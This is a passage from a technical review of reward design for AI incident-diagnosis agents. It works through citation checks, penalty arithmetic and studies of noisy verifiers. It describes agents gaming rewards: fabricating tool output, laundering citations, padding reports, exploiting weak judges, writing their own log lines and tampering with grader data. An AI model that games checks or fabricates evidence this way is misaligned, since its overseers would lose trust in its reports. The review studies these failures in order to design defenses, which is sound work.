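Suppose a model is 90% confident that a log excerpt is helpful. The software then swaps in an unrelated excerpt. If the model's confidence falls to 20%, it scores 0.7. If its confidence stays at 90%, the model scores zero, because its judgment evidently didn't depend on the text. In the main experiments, the software tests at most one step per attempt and recomputes only the verdict, which limits the extra computation.

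The third part scores the final answer. A model judge rates how well the cited documents support the answer, and another score measures whether it is correct. Training emphasizes support more at first, then shifts toward correctness as the agent improves.

Ma and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model this way and compared it with DeepResearcher, an existing agent that they retrained with the same tools but rewarded only for format and correct answers. The new agent's accuracy, as graded by a model, was 4 to 11 percentage points higher on all seven test sets, five of which came from datasets that the researchers hadn't used in training.

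Adding an irrelevant tool also lowered the new agent's score less than DeepResearcher's. On a set of biomedical questions, the new agent's score fell from 45.6 to 43.9, while DeepResearcher's fell from 38.9 to 31.8.

The most direct evidence on whether agents use what their tools return comes from a test that replaced the text of a tool's response with the single word "content". DeepResearcher wrote that it had found the information and moved on. The new agent marked the result as unhelpful and tried another tool. The researchers say this contrast was consistent across questions, but they show only one example and give no rate. That rate would be the most useful number for diagnosis reports, because an agent that claims to have found something in an empty result is fabricating tool output.

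Higher scores alone don't show that the new agent depends more on its evidence. It differed from DeepResearcher in its format, its initial training on examples from GPT-5 and several rewards, any of which could have improved its answers. Training with two steps per attempt instead of one was more stable and led to higher final performance, which suggests that altering the evidence helped. Removing the reward for support made training unstable and often caused it to collapse.

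### What alteration would test in a diagnosis

The reward in *Proof-of-Use* has two weaknesses for telemetry. First, it tests the agent's judgment of whether a result was helpful, not its final conclusion. An agent could learn to notice when a log excerpt is off topic, lower its confidence, and still report the cause it first guessed. Second, it is much easier to notice that a page about gardening doesn't help explain a payments failure than to notice that a connection limit went up instead of down.

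The test for unhelpful results could even do harm, because it rewards an agent for becoming more confident when given model-written text that looks relevant but may be false. Training a diagnosis agent this way might make it more likely to accept a misleading log line, although the agent cannot detect that the training software invented the text.

A test environment allows a more demanding version, because the grader can change one fact and run the investigation again. In the payments incident, it could alter the configuration record so that the limit rises from 50 to 500 instead of falling to 5. An agent that reads the record should stop blaming a reduced limit. One that guessed from the timeout error will give the same answer as before. The grader can measure the difference over several runs:

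dependence = P(blames reduced limit | original) − P(blames reduced limit | altered)

If the agent blames the reduced limit in all eight original runs and one of eight altered runs, the dependence is 0.875. If it still blames the limit in seven of the altered runs, the dependence is 0.125, and the record made little difference. Running the original several times is essential because a model can give different answers to the same incident by chance. The *DataTrace* pilot lacked this comparison.

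The grader also has to change every record that reveals the fact. If the log still contains "pool resized to 5", an agent that keeps its diagnosis may have read that line and sensibly trusted it over the altered record. Stored tool responses like those in *Cloud-OpsBench* make such edits possible, and its lists of equivalent evidence would help find the records to change. But the altered incident would contain timeouts with no recorded cause, so the grader couldn't expect a new correct diagnosis. The grader could only check that the agent dropped the old one and, ideally, said the cause was unknown.

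## How the checks become a reward

Training requires one number per report, so the grader has to combine its verdicts on the citations with its verdict on the diagnosis. The payments report names the right cause, but only one of its five citations passes all three checks. C1, C4 and C5 exist. Of these, the agent retrieved only C1 and C4, and of those two, only C1 supports its claim.

Suppose a correct diagnosis earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. The grader could multiply that by the share of citations that pass, which is averaging. It could subtract a fixed penalty for each citation that fails. Or it could use a gate, which sets the reward to zero if any citation fails. With a penalty of 0.1, the payments report earns:

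| Checks applied | Citations that pass | Averaging | Penalty | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | C1, C4, C5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Existence and retrieval | C1, C4 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Existence, retrieval and support | C1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 |

An agent can raise an averaged reward by padding its report with valid citations. If it adds five more timeout errors that it really retrieved, six of its ten citations pass and its reward rises from 0.2 to 0.6, even though the invented memory kill is still in the report. Padding doesn't help under a penalty or a gate, but both give full marks to a correct report with no citations, so they work only if the grader also requires some evidence.

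### The same report in a group of attempts

Group Relative Policy Optimization compares each attempt with the others in its group, so a reward of 0.6 can be good or bad. Take the earlier group of eight, in which six attempts name the wrong cause, one is the payments report, and one is correct with honest evidence. With all three checks applied, the payments report gets these advantages:

| Rule | Reward | Advantage |
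|---|---|---|
| Cause only | 1 | +1.73 |
| Penalty of 0.1 per citation | 0.6 | +1.11 |
| Averaging | 0.2 | +0.15 |
| Gate | 0 | −0.38 |

Only the gate makes the report with invented evidence less likely. Under the other rules, training still reinforces the whole report, including the invented evidence, because it scores higher than six wrong diagnoses. Training reinforces the honest report more strongly, so that report should eventually become the more likely one, but on a hard task a small penalty can leave invented evidence with a positive advantage for a long time.

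The gate is less useful on hard tasks, because a wrong diagnosis already earns zero whether the report quotes real telemetry or invents it. A penalty gives the report with invented telemetry a lower score, which helps early in training, when most diagnoses are wrong.

If a task is easy enough that all eight attempts name the right cause, and only the payments report has bad citations, that report's advantage is −2.65 under averaging, the penalty or the gate. Even a penalty of 0.01 would give the same advantage, because dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels out the penalty's size. If the grader wrongly penalized an honest report instead, that report would also get −2.65. Some versions of the method leave out this division, so a small penalty has only a small effect on the advantage.

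### When inventing evidence pays

An agent gains nothing from an invented citation if the reward depends only on the cause. Once the grader requires evidence, invention can earn something. Suppose the grader adds 0.2 to any report with at least three supporting records, and the agent has found only two. Let g be the gain from inventing the third, d the probability that the grader detects it, and p the penalty for a detected invention. If detection also cancels the gain, the expected change in reward is:

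(1 − d)g − dp

Inventing telemetry increases the expected reward if (1 − d)g > dp, so the penalty p must be at least g(1 − d)/d to deter it. The agent doesn't need to work this out, because training makes invention more common if it scores better on average.

Many rewards simply add up separate terms, so a detected invention may keep its gain. A judge model might give 0.2 for a convincing argument, for example, while a separate lookup subtracts the penalty. Inventing then pays if g > dp, and the penalty has to be at least g/d. For a gain of 0.2:

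| Detection probability | Penalty needed if detection cancels the gain | Penalty needed if the gain remains |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 0.3 | 0.47 | 0.67 |

Raising the detection rate from 0.3 to 0.9 cuts the necessary penalty by a factor of 21 when detection cancels the gain, so it makes sense to improve the lookup before raising the penalty. The detection rate also differs by fault, so a single penalty will be too low for some faults and needlessly high for others.

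A gate is a large penalty because a correct report that fails it loses its whole reward of 1. By the same formula, a gate deters inventing telemetry to gain 0.2 whenever the chance of detection is above about 17%.

### The cost of rejecting honest citations

Large penalties are safe only if the grader rarely rejects honest citations. Suppose it wrongly rejects 5% of them, independently. An honest report with ten citations then has a 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, chance of passing a gate that requires every citation to pass. A report with two citations has a 90% chance, so the agent would learn to cite less.

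Exact string matching would do far worse. In Kartáč and colleagues' test, it rejected 19.8% of GPT-5.4's quotes, and nearly all the rejected quotes were real. At that rate, about 11% of reports with ten quotes would pass.

Penalties have a milder version of the same problem. At a 5% false rejection rate, ten honest citations lose an average of 0.01 in total with the penalty of 0.02, and 0.24 with the penalty of 0.47. A check that misses most invented citations needs a larger penalty, so each false rejection takes more from an honest agent's score. The grader can reduce this loss by leaving "cannot tell" verdicts out of the score.

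A graded gate is a compromise. He, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Veri-R1*, trained models with 3 billion parameters to search for evidence about a claim and label the claim as supported, refuted or undecidable. For the first two labels, the reward was:

R = 2 × (label correct) × w + evidence score + format score

The weight w is 1 if the model cites all the evidence that human annotators listed, 0.5 if it cites more than half but not all, and 0 otherwise. The evidence score is the number of items in both the cited and listed evidence, divided by the number of distinct items across the two sets, so citing unlisted evidence lowers the score.

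On FEVER's Wikipedia claims, the Qwen model's share of answers with both the right label and the right evidence rose from 19% to 49%. When the researchers removed w but kept the evidence score, the model's coverage of the listed evidence dropped sharply after about 60 training steps. Coverage partly recovered but stayed lower than in the version with w. This suggests why multiplying the terms can work better than adding them. If they are only added, a model can lose some of the evidence score and still get the full reward for the label.

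*Veri-R1*'s formula has no term for whether the model retrieved what it cited. If the required evidence in the payments incident is the configuration change, a timeout error and a trace, the payments report cites two of the three and earns half the reward for its diagnosis, even though the agent guessed one of those two citations, C5.

### Testing a reward before training on it

Researchers can look for such gaps without training anything. In *HERALD*, Liu and colleagues took saved runs of search agents, which answer questions by retrieving and citing passages, and edited one aspect of each run. If the edited run scores at least as well as the original, the reward has a loophole.

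Their starting reward, written here in words, was typical of the field:

R₀ = 1.15 × answer quality + 1.05 × grounding + 0.30 × format − 0.04 × tool cost − 0.80 × invalid actions − 0.55 × rule violations − 0.004 × length

The rule violations term averages seven yes/no flags. One is for citing a passage that was not retrieved, so that flag alone lowers the reward by only 0.55/7, or about 0.08.

Liu and colleagues then defined three exact detectors, each with its own additional penalty and a matching edit:

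| Detector | What it flags | Extra penalty | The edit that tests it |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | An answer given without any search | 1.6 | Delete all searches and keep the answer and citations |
| L | A citation of a real passage that the agent never retrieved | 1.2 | Replace a citation with a real, unretrieved passage |
| F | A citation of a passage that doesn't exist | 1.0 | Replace a citation with a made-up identifier |

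L is a retrieval check and F is an existence check. The edit for L is citation laundering. To make this edit realistic, a program chose up to eight replacement passages that shared words with the question and answer, without seeing the correct answer.

The main test covered 593 questions that require facts from several passages, with runs by Qwen3 8B. A reward for the answer alone failed to penalize any of the three edits, as one would expect, since none of them changes the answer. Adding a cost for tool use made deleting the searches profitable. The starting reward R₀ caught every deleted search and every made-up identifier, but not every laundered citation:

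| Reward | Laundering succeeds, closest-matching passage | Laundering succeeds, best-scoring passage |
|---|---|---|
| R₀ | 4.30% | 6.66% |
| R₀ with the penalty for L | 0% | 0% |
| R₀ with the penalties for U, L and F | 0% | 0% |
| A larger bundle of penalties | 1.69% | 3.37% |

With zero successes in 593 questions, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/593), or about 0.50%. This bound applies only to edits like these. A different search method for replacement passages raised the success rate under R₀ to 13.74% with 16 candidates, but none succeeded with the penalty for L. In saved runs from four models, the best-scoring edits succeeded in 10.6% to 19.6% of cases under R₀ and in none with the stronger penalty.

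The size of the penalty also mattered. Laundering still succeeded in 4.0% of cases with a penalty of 0.3 and in 3.2% with a penalty of 0.6. This fits the incentive calculation. The detector for L catches all of these edits, so d is 1, but the gain from the rest of the reward remains even when an edit is detected. The penalty therefore has to exceed the largest gain, which was 0.81 here. A penalty of 1.2 is large enough, but 0.6 is not.

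### How penalties cancel

The larger bundle had more penalties, including the one for L, yet it let some laundering through again. An edit can switch one penalty on and another off, and what counts is the net change:

change in reward = change in R₀ − Σ penalty × (flag after − flag before)

Here a flag is 1 if its detector fires and 0 if it doesn't. One of the added penalties, worth 0.8, applied when an agent cited a passage that the benchmark's annotators hadn't listed as support. In one saved run, the agent had honestly cited such a passage. The edit swapped it for a real passage the agent had never retrieved:

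| Part of the reward | Change |
|---|---|
| R₀ | +0.81 |
| Penalty for an unretrieved citation, now on | −1.20 |
| Total with only this penalty added | −0.39 |
| Penalty for an unlisted citation, now off | +0.80 |
| Total with the larger bundle | +0.41 |

Nearly all the successful edits under the larger bundle came from runs where the original had the 0.8 penalty. The best-scoring edits succeeded 13.92% of the time in those runs, compared with 0.22% in the others.

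False rejection is the underlying problem. The annotators' lists were incomplete, so the 0.8 penalty applied to honest citations of useful passages that the lists omitted. Only 74% of the runs that followed all the visible rules avoided the bundle's extra penalties. An agent already penalized for an honest citation has less to lose by replacing it with a dishonest one.

A diagnosis grader could easily make this mistake. Suppose the agent reads "pool resized to 5" in the payments log and cites it, but the grader's list of expected evidence contains only the change log. The grader deducts 0.8 for this honest citation. If the agent instead cites the configuration change without having retrieved it, the grader deducts 1.2, which is 0.4 more. If any other term in the reward adds more than 0.4 for citing the expected record, the agent scores higher by guessing.

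Accepting equivalent records would remove the unfair penalty. Another solution is to rank reports by the retrieval check first and use the rest of the reward only to break ties. No bonus can then make up for a laundered citation. Liu and colleagues tried this ordering on the saved runs, and it never chose a laundered version.

This suggests choosing the rule to suit each check. Comparing identifiers with a complete tool log should almost never reject an honest citation, so that check can be a gate. Quote matching should become a gate only after its error rates have been measured. Checking whether the telemetry supports the diagnosis takes judgment, so a modest penalty or bonus suits it better.

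### What changed when a model trained on it

Liu and colleagues also ran the training twice, starting from the same model and using the same questions and settings, except that only one run had the extra penalty for L. Each run stopped after about 5 million generated tokens. The researchers then tested both trained models on 256 new questions from each of three benchmarks.

They had decided in advance that the penalty should not cost accuracy. To pass, the whole 95% interval for the change in exactly correct answers had to be above −2 percentage points:

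| Benchmark | Change in accuracy | 95% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | +3.5 points | +0.4 to +6.6 | Pass |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | +1.6 | −2.0 to +5.1 | Pass, narrowly |
| MuSiQue | −0.8 | −3.5 to +2.0 | Fail |

The MuSiQue test couldn't rule out an accuracy loss of more than two points, but it didn't show that accuracy fell. Averaged over the benchmarks, citation precision rose by 2.0 points and the share of supporting passages cited rose by 1.5 points. On two of the three benchmarks, the new model's runs were also 2.7 and 2.3 points harder to launder successfully when scored with R₀.

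These gains are hard to credit to the penalty, because it almost never applied. The detector fired in 18 of 58,368 training attempts. Those 18 were in seven of the roughly 7,300 groups of eight attempts, and the penalty changed the advantages in only five of those seven. Each reward was used in only one training run, so ordinary variation between runs could explain a two-point difference. Natural laundering didn't fall either. The model trained on R₀ never did it in 3,840 test answers, and the model trained with the extra penalty did it seven times.

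In the other two groups, normalization canceled the penalty. If q is the share of attempts in a group that the detector flags, the average squared change that a penalty λ makes to the centered rewards is:

λ²q(1 − q)

The penalty has no effect when the detector flags every attempt in a group, because subtracting the group's average cancels it. Liu and colleagues explain both cases this way, but this can't be the explanation for both. Two fully flagged groups would contain 16 flagged attempts, which leaves only two for the other five groups.

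The expression is largest when the detector flags half the attempts. That is encouraging for an existence check on diagnosis reports, because Riddell and colleagues found invented evidence in about half of their transcripts. At that rate, the detector would fire in most groups. With newer models that invent evidence less often, it might fire as rarely as the laundering detector, and researchers would need tasks that provoke invented evidence, such as incidents in which a tool fails.

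### Training on checks that make mistakes

Every check has some error rate, and research on noisy verifiers (automatic graders that sometimes give the wrong verdict) looks at how much a training run can tolerate. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, summarize a verifier with one number:

J = share of good attempts it accepts − share of bad attempts it accepts

In their analysis, bad attempts die out if J is positive, and noise mostly affects how long that takes. If J is zero, training drifts, and if J is negative, bad attempts take over. In experiments that trained a small Qwen model to write Python using deliberately corrupted test results, the direction of training changed at J = 0, as predicted.

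For a gate, J applies to the whole report. In this example, honest reports have ten honest citations, and dishonest ones have nine honest citations and one invented one. The grader again rejects 5% of honest citations by mistake. If it detects 90% of inventions, it accepts 60% of the honest reports and 6% of the dishonest ones, so J is 0.54. If it detects only 30%, it accepts 44% of the dishonest ones, and J falls to 0.16. Both values are positive, so training should favor honest reports in either case, but the signal is much weaker in the second.

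Real training runs end before the noise averages out, so the kind of error matters too. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, reports results from Rad and colleagues' experiments. At a J of 0.3, the model scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances. With a clean verifier, it scored 20.8.

The most optimistic figures come from Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained Qwen3 8B on short programming problems and inverted the test results for some of them. With 20% of the groups inverted, the average score late in training was within one percentage point of the score from training without inversions. With 30% inverted, it was about two points lower. The intervals include larger losses, up to 2.9 points at 20%.

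But their method inverted the results for every attempt in a group together, so each group's advantages are either exactly right or exactly reversed. On average, they still point the right way as long as fewer than half the groups are inverted. Errors in individual attempts did more damage. At a 10% error rate, the final score was 0.863 when Plesner and colleagues inverted whole attempts and 0.852 when they inverted single test results, compared with 0.884 for clean training. They ran each of these noisy versions only twice.

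Citation checks are likely to make errors that differ between attempts at the same incident, which is the more damaging kind, because whether a quote matches depends on how each attempt copied it. Some errors will affect every attempt at an incident, such as when the parser mistakes a host name for fixed text.

Gupta and Joshi conclude that the structure of an error matters more than its frequency. Random errors mostly slow learning, but false acceptances that a model can learn to trigger may stop or destroy progress, even if they are rare at first. They cite an experiment from *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) in which the verifier accepted any answer containing a certain word. When that word was "python", the share of correct answers ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a clean verifier. A trigger that worked only half the time didn't come to dominate the model's answers, because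 it earned too little reward. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* also warns that neither the overall error rate nor J predicts such outcomes. A grader that accepts 2% of invented quotes at random is therefore much safer than one that accepts every invented quote of a particular form.

False rejections are less dangerous and sometimes useful. Rule-based checkers for mathematics mostly make this kind of error, often because of formatting. In one audit that Gupta and Joshi describe, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of one configuration's failures. Models learn to avoid such rejections by changing their format. A diagnosis agent that learned to copy log lines character for character would be easier to check and no less honest. But it can't avoid rejections caused by redaction, so the grader has to account for redaction.

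### Correcting for known error rates

If researchers know how often a check errs, they can adjust the reward. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, derive this correction for a pass/fail verdict:

corrected reward = (verdict − a) / (1 − a − r)

Here the verdict is 1 or 0, a is the false acceptance rate and r is the false rejection rate. With a = 0.10 and r = 0.05, a pass becomes 1.06 and a fail becomes −0.12. Honest reports then average 1 and dishonest ones 0, as they would with a perfect check.

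In group-based training, Cai and colleagues apply the adjustment after normalization, because subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation would otherwise undo it. They also give a version that needs only the false rejection rate, which is often easier to measure.

They estimate that rate during training by sending a random sample of rejected answers to a second, model-based verifier. Suppose a grader accepts 900 quotes and rejects 100. The second verifier reviews 20 of the rejected quotes and finds that 8 were real, which implies that about 40 of the 100 were real. If all the accepted quotes are real, the false rejection rate is about 40/940, or 4.3%.

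For telemetry, such a sample is probably more useful for finding faults in the lookup than for adjusting the reward. The correction assumes that errors are unrelated to what the agent wrote, but a quote lookup fails on particular kinds of line, such as those wrapped by a terminal. Fixing the rule for wrapped lines removes those errors.

### No published run on telemetry yet

*HERALD* and Ma and colleagues' *Proof-of-Use* trained search agents with retrieval checks. But no published training run appears to score a diagnosis agent by looking up its quoted telemetry in the environment's records.

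*DataTrace*, one of the closest examples, rewards evidence coverage and penalizes the agent for blaming a planted decoy, but its formula never compares the text of a report with the data. The other close examples also leave out this comparison.

*TRACE* (Sun, Shi and He, 2026) trained an agent to explain sudden changes in simulated advertising campaigns. The agent has to include supporting evidence in its final answer, but the reward scores only the cause, the affected group of customers or placements, and the format. By that measure, training raised a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model from 15.9% fully correct answers to 63.7% after imitating examples and 75.7% after reinforcement learning, compared with 68.6% for Claude Opus 5. The trained agent also made 11.7 tool calls per investigation, down from 22.1 for the original model. It may have learned to ask better questions or to settle for less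 evidence, and the reward would be the same either way.

*AOI* (2026) trains part of a cloud diagnosis system. A model judge scores most of the reward, including how accurately the agent summarizes its previous step. The judge might detect an invented log line in that summary, but the scoring doesn't include looking the line up.

Other work supplies parts of what such a run would need. *From Structured Graphs to Unstructured Evidence* (2026) describes a diagnosis agent that can get data only through a fixed set of tools. Any identifier it mentions that no tool returned must therefore be a hallucination, which can be caught by checking the tool log. A reward could use this detection rule directly. For agents that analyze data, *VeriGraph* (2026) uses a reward that penalizes an invalid step in the chain of evidence even when the final number is right. Tian and colleagues suggest that their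 benchmark's scores could serve as training rewards.

Gupta and Joshi searched for work up to September 2026 and likewise found audits of the verifiers used for agents but no studies of how those verifiers' errors affect training. For now, the support for including an existence check in the reward comes from the incentive calculation and results from other tasks.

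## How agents can pass the checks without honest evidence

Training reinforces whatever scores well, so an agent can learn to exploit any gap in a check. Citation laundering, tool-call hacking and selective quotation are examples. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) recommends asking which property a record supports, by which mechanism and against which threat, instead of whether it is verifiable in general. The table applies that question to diagnosis reports. The experiments in the last column all come from other tasks.

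| Evasion | What the check fails to require | Repair | Seen in experiments? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real but uninformative lines | That the line supports a step of the diagnosis | Evidence for each causal step | A reward credited them, but training didn't clearly add more |
| Many extra citations | That each one adds something | Counting precision | Yes, as padding in long answers |
| Vague or missing claims | That the report contains something to check | Required fields and no credit for empty reports | Yes, as one-word answers |
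| Very broad queries | That the agent selected the record | Counting the precision of queries | Yes, in a chemistry agent |
| Claims that a judge wrongly accepts | That every part of the claim has support | A stronger judge and narrower questions | Yes |
| Records the agent caused | That the record is independent of the agent | Separating records by who wrote them | Only reasoned for telemetry |
| Changes to the records or the grader | That the grader's data is intact | A copy the agent can't write to | Attempts, on agent benchmarks |

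### Real lines that prove nothing

An agent could guess that the connection limit fell and cite three routine log lines, each next to the accurate claim that payments passed a health check. Every citation passes the checks, but none of them supports the diagnosis.

Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, found a reward with this gap when they retrained five published methods for making models more accurate. One method, from *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), uses this reward:

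R = F / (T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μ × relevance

F is the number of supported claims, T is the total number of claims, and relevance is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to a reference model's answer. In practice the first term outweighed relevance, so a true claim that didn't address the question received about as much reward as a useful one. The reward rose with the number of these filler claims, and 36% of the trained model's biographies contained some.

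Training doesn't seem to have taught the model to add irrelevant claims, though. Filtering them out lowered precision on the biographies by 6.8 percentage points for the untrained model and by only 4.1 points for the trained one. But the training runs were shorter than the original ones, and a model trained for longer might have exploited the gap more.

Requiring evidence for each causal step would fix this. In the payments incident, the report would have to show that the limit fell, that payments ran out of connections and that checkout slowed down as a result. *DataTrace* describes a reward of this kind for inspection, in which the agent earns credit the first time it covers each piece of needed evidence, and then for the confirmed cause. If the same rule applied to citations, citing a health check would earn nothing, and neither would citing a second timeout error.

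This repair needs a list of the steps, which may leave out other valid ways to establish the cause. A relevance filter needs no list but makes more mistakes. Amatya and colleagues compared their filter's decisions with labels from two people. The filter was right about 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed. If it were used in a reward, nearly half of its rejections would penalize relevant evidence.

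### Citations added for volume

An agent can pad its report with valid citations to raise an averaged score. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, saw similar padding when they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on medical questions. Each question came with a rubric, a weighted list of things a good answer should contain. The usual reward is recall, the share of the rubric that the answer covers. The researchers added precision, the share of sentences that are both necessary and correct, and combined the two:

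R = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| | Recall | Precision | Length, relative to the untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.6% | 46.6% | 1.0 |
| Trained on recall only | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.8 |
| Trained on both | 32.5% | 53.2% | 1.5 |

The formula gives a low score if either coverage or precision is low, so more coverage can't make up for poor precision. A plain average of the two did worse on recall, at 26.2%. Adding "necessary" and "correct" to the rubric as two more items barely helped, with precision at 27.6%.

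The repair lowered recall by about three points, which could leave useful evidence out of a diagnosis report. The repair also depends on judging necessity, which models do poorly. The training judge's verdicts on necessity correlated at only 0.53 with those of stronger models, compared with 0.70 for factual correctness.

To improve these verdicts, Ryu and colleagues gave each rubric item one unit of credit and split it equally among the sentences that addressed it. A sentence counts as necessary if its total credit reaches a threshold. If a report quotes six timeout errors that support only one step, each gets a sixth of a unit. All six then pass or fail together, so the rule can't keep one and discard the other five. A telemetry grader could instead merge citations that share a template, a component and a claim before scoring them. That would lose information when repetition matters, for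 example when an agent cites the same error from every server to show that the problem isn't limited to one.

A fixed limit on citations takes less work to enforce. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026), which trains agents to write and answer peer reviews, penalizes duplicate references and more than 3.5 citations per source. An agent can still pad its report up to the limit, and a complicated failure may need more citations than the limit allows.

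### Reports with too little to check

If a report blames "problems in the database layer" and cites nothing, a lookup program has no quote or number to test. When Amatya and colleagues retrained a method called FAITH, the resulting model often answered open-ended instructions in one word and averaged 0.1 checkable claims per answer. Its precision was 10.1% when answers without claims scored zero and 78.1% when the researchers excluded those answers. A grader that skips reports without checkable claims could therefore rank the least informative agent first.

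Required fields for the component, period, value and unit make vague claims easy to detect. *DR Tulu* (2025), which trains research agents, uses a judge to decide whether an uncited claim needs a citation. It also gives no credit for citation format to an answer that cites nothing.

The cost is that an agent with an empty field to fill may invent something to put there. It needs a way to answer "unknown", and the reward for that answer has to be small. KnowRL, another of the five methods, gives 2 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for declining. If p is the chance of being right, answering is better only if:

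2p − (1 − p) > 1, or p > 2/3

Few diagnosis agents are right that often on hard incidents, so most would learn to decline to answer under this reward. Amatya and colleagues saw KnowRL collapse into refusals whenever they used its published learning rate or skipped the initial training on examples. If a correct diagnosis earns 1, a wrong one 0 and "unknown" 0.1, an agent does better on average by answering whenever its chance of being right is above 10%.

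### Queries that return everything

If an agent requests all the logs, nearly every record ends up in E, the set of records its tools returned, so the retrieval check adds nothing to the existence check. Evidence coverage also reaches 100%, even though the agent may not have noticed any of the records that matter.

*One Policy Is Enough* (2026) observed something close to this in an agent that answers chemistry questions with software tools. The reward was the share of the required tool calls that the agent made, with no penalty for extra calls. After training, the agent averaged 18.3 calls per question when 3.15 were needed, and about half were repeats. In 97% of attempts, it used up its budget without giving an answer. Adding precision to the reward reduced the average to about three calls, and the agent always answered.

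Precision is harder to apply to an investigation because a good agent reads many records that turn out to be irrelevant. Checking the cart deployment is useful even when the agent rules it out. *Cloud-OpsBench* found that a more persistent agent gathered complete evidence far more often, and a heavy penalty for extra queries could undo that gain. A milder rule would count a record as retrieved only if its query returned fewer than, say, 200 records, but it would sometimes reject an agent that had read a longer output.

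### Claims that a weak judge accepts

Some parts of the support check need a judge model. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model against a judge model on medical and science questions, using either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 scored the same answers, but its scores had no effect on training. Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel on 83% of medical rubric items and 76% of science items, and the strong judge agreed with it on 92% of both.

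With the weak judge, the reward rose sharply while the panel's score rose much less and leveled off. Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the rubric items that the judge had newly credited and calculated the share that all three panel models rejected:

| Training judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, with no upward trend | 19% to 28%, with no upward trend |

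A stronger judge reduced the exploitation but did not end it. The figures leave out items that only one or two panel models rejected, so the true shares may be higher. But the panel makes mistakes, and the researchers ran each setup only once.

On HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, but the weak judge's reward didn't show this decline. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this kind of training, explains that exploiting a reward raises it, so the reward can't reveal the exploitation. It recommends saving each part of the reward and enough of the tool responses to check whether the agent's answers are based on them.

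Mahmoud and colleagues also classified the judges' errors. In 33% of the errors, the judge accepted a claim with a required part missing. In 21% it accepted text that only matched the topic, and in 18% it inferred a statement that the answer never made. The proportions were similar for both judges, although the weak judge made about seven times as many errors. A judge of the payments report could make the first error if it is asked in a single question whether the evidence shows both a lower limit and the resulting timeouts. Asking about each separately makes it harder for a timeout alone to earn credit for both.

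Hiding the rest of the report from the judge should also help. Sauron, the verifier from *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, shows its judging model only the claim and the cited passage. It detected 97% of 637 inserted failures and wrongly flagged 2% of the matching clean runs. Each check cost about $0.21, so grading as many attempts as *HERALD*'s 58,368 would cost roughly $12,000. Nobody has reported training an agent against Sauron, and inserted failures don't adapt to the verifier as a trained agent might.

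A better judge also can't fix an incomplete rubric. In the medical run with the strong judge, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's on 78.4% when it didn't. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded including something, so training made the answers more complete but also longer and less accurate.

### Evidence the agent produced

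An agent investigating the payments service may send it a test request. If the request times out, the service logs an error that the agent can retrieve and quote. The log line is real, but it doesn't show what happened at 14:02. An agent with permission to write files could also write a log line itself. The existence and retrieval checks can pass in both cases because neither tests where a record came from.

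*Truthgate* (2026) includes coding tasks that require agents to submit test logs, and its scorer flags any log that the agent wrote directly instead of producing it by running the tests. No published experiment seems to show a diagnosis agent fabricating telemetry in this way.

Rejecting every record that the agent caused would go too far, because probing a service is a normal way to investigate. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) has a useful rule for agents that work at a command line. Running a test or querying a service counts as verification, but an unsupported statement that the result looks correct does not. A telemetry grader could separate records in a similar way:

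| Origin of the record | What it can support |
|---|---|
| The system, before the agent started | Claims about the failure |
| The system, responding to the agent's test | Claims about how the system behaves now |
| The agent, writing the text itself | Nothing |

The simplest way to separate records the agent caused from genuine ones is to copy the telemetry before the agent starts. If the failure is still going on, the copy will lack genuine records that arrive later. The alternative is to label the agent's requests with an identifier that each service passes on, as traces already do. Labels don't help with totals, because if the agent sends 20 test requests that time out, the timeout counter rises from 412 to 432 and the metric doesn't show which timeouts the agent caused. The grader would have to subtract them using its own log of the agent's requests.

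### Changes to the records or the grader

All the checks depend on the grader's data being intact. An agent that could edit this data could remove a contradiction or add support for an invented claim, and every later check would give the wrong verdict. *BenchShield* (2026) found reward hacking of various kinds in 314 of 456 agent runs, and the ordinary records were almost never enough to show whether an attempt had affected the score.

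The fix is to grade against a copy that the agent can't write to. *Claw-Eval* (2026) also adds its grading files only after the agent has stopped. It scores the agent using the record of its actions, the requests that outside services logged and a snapshot of the final state, so it doesn't have to rely on the agent's account. For a frozen incident, every training attempt can use the same protected copy. A live system needs a new copy for each attempt, which takes much more storage.

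As with tool receipts, signing records adds little when the agent can't write to the copy being checked. In *Truthgate*, a judge that read the copy kept by the software running the agent caught everything that the scorer caught using signed records. The signatures did protect against later tampering. When the researchers removed four records from a signed bundle and adjusted its checksums to match, the bundle failed verification. But as *Agentic process evidence* (2026) points out, a valid signature doesn't show that a record is complete or that its contents are true. A log line that the agent wrote can therefore be false even if its signature is valid.

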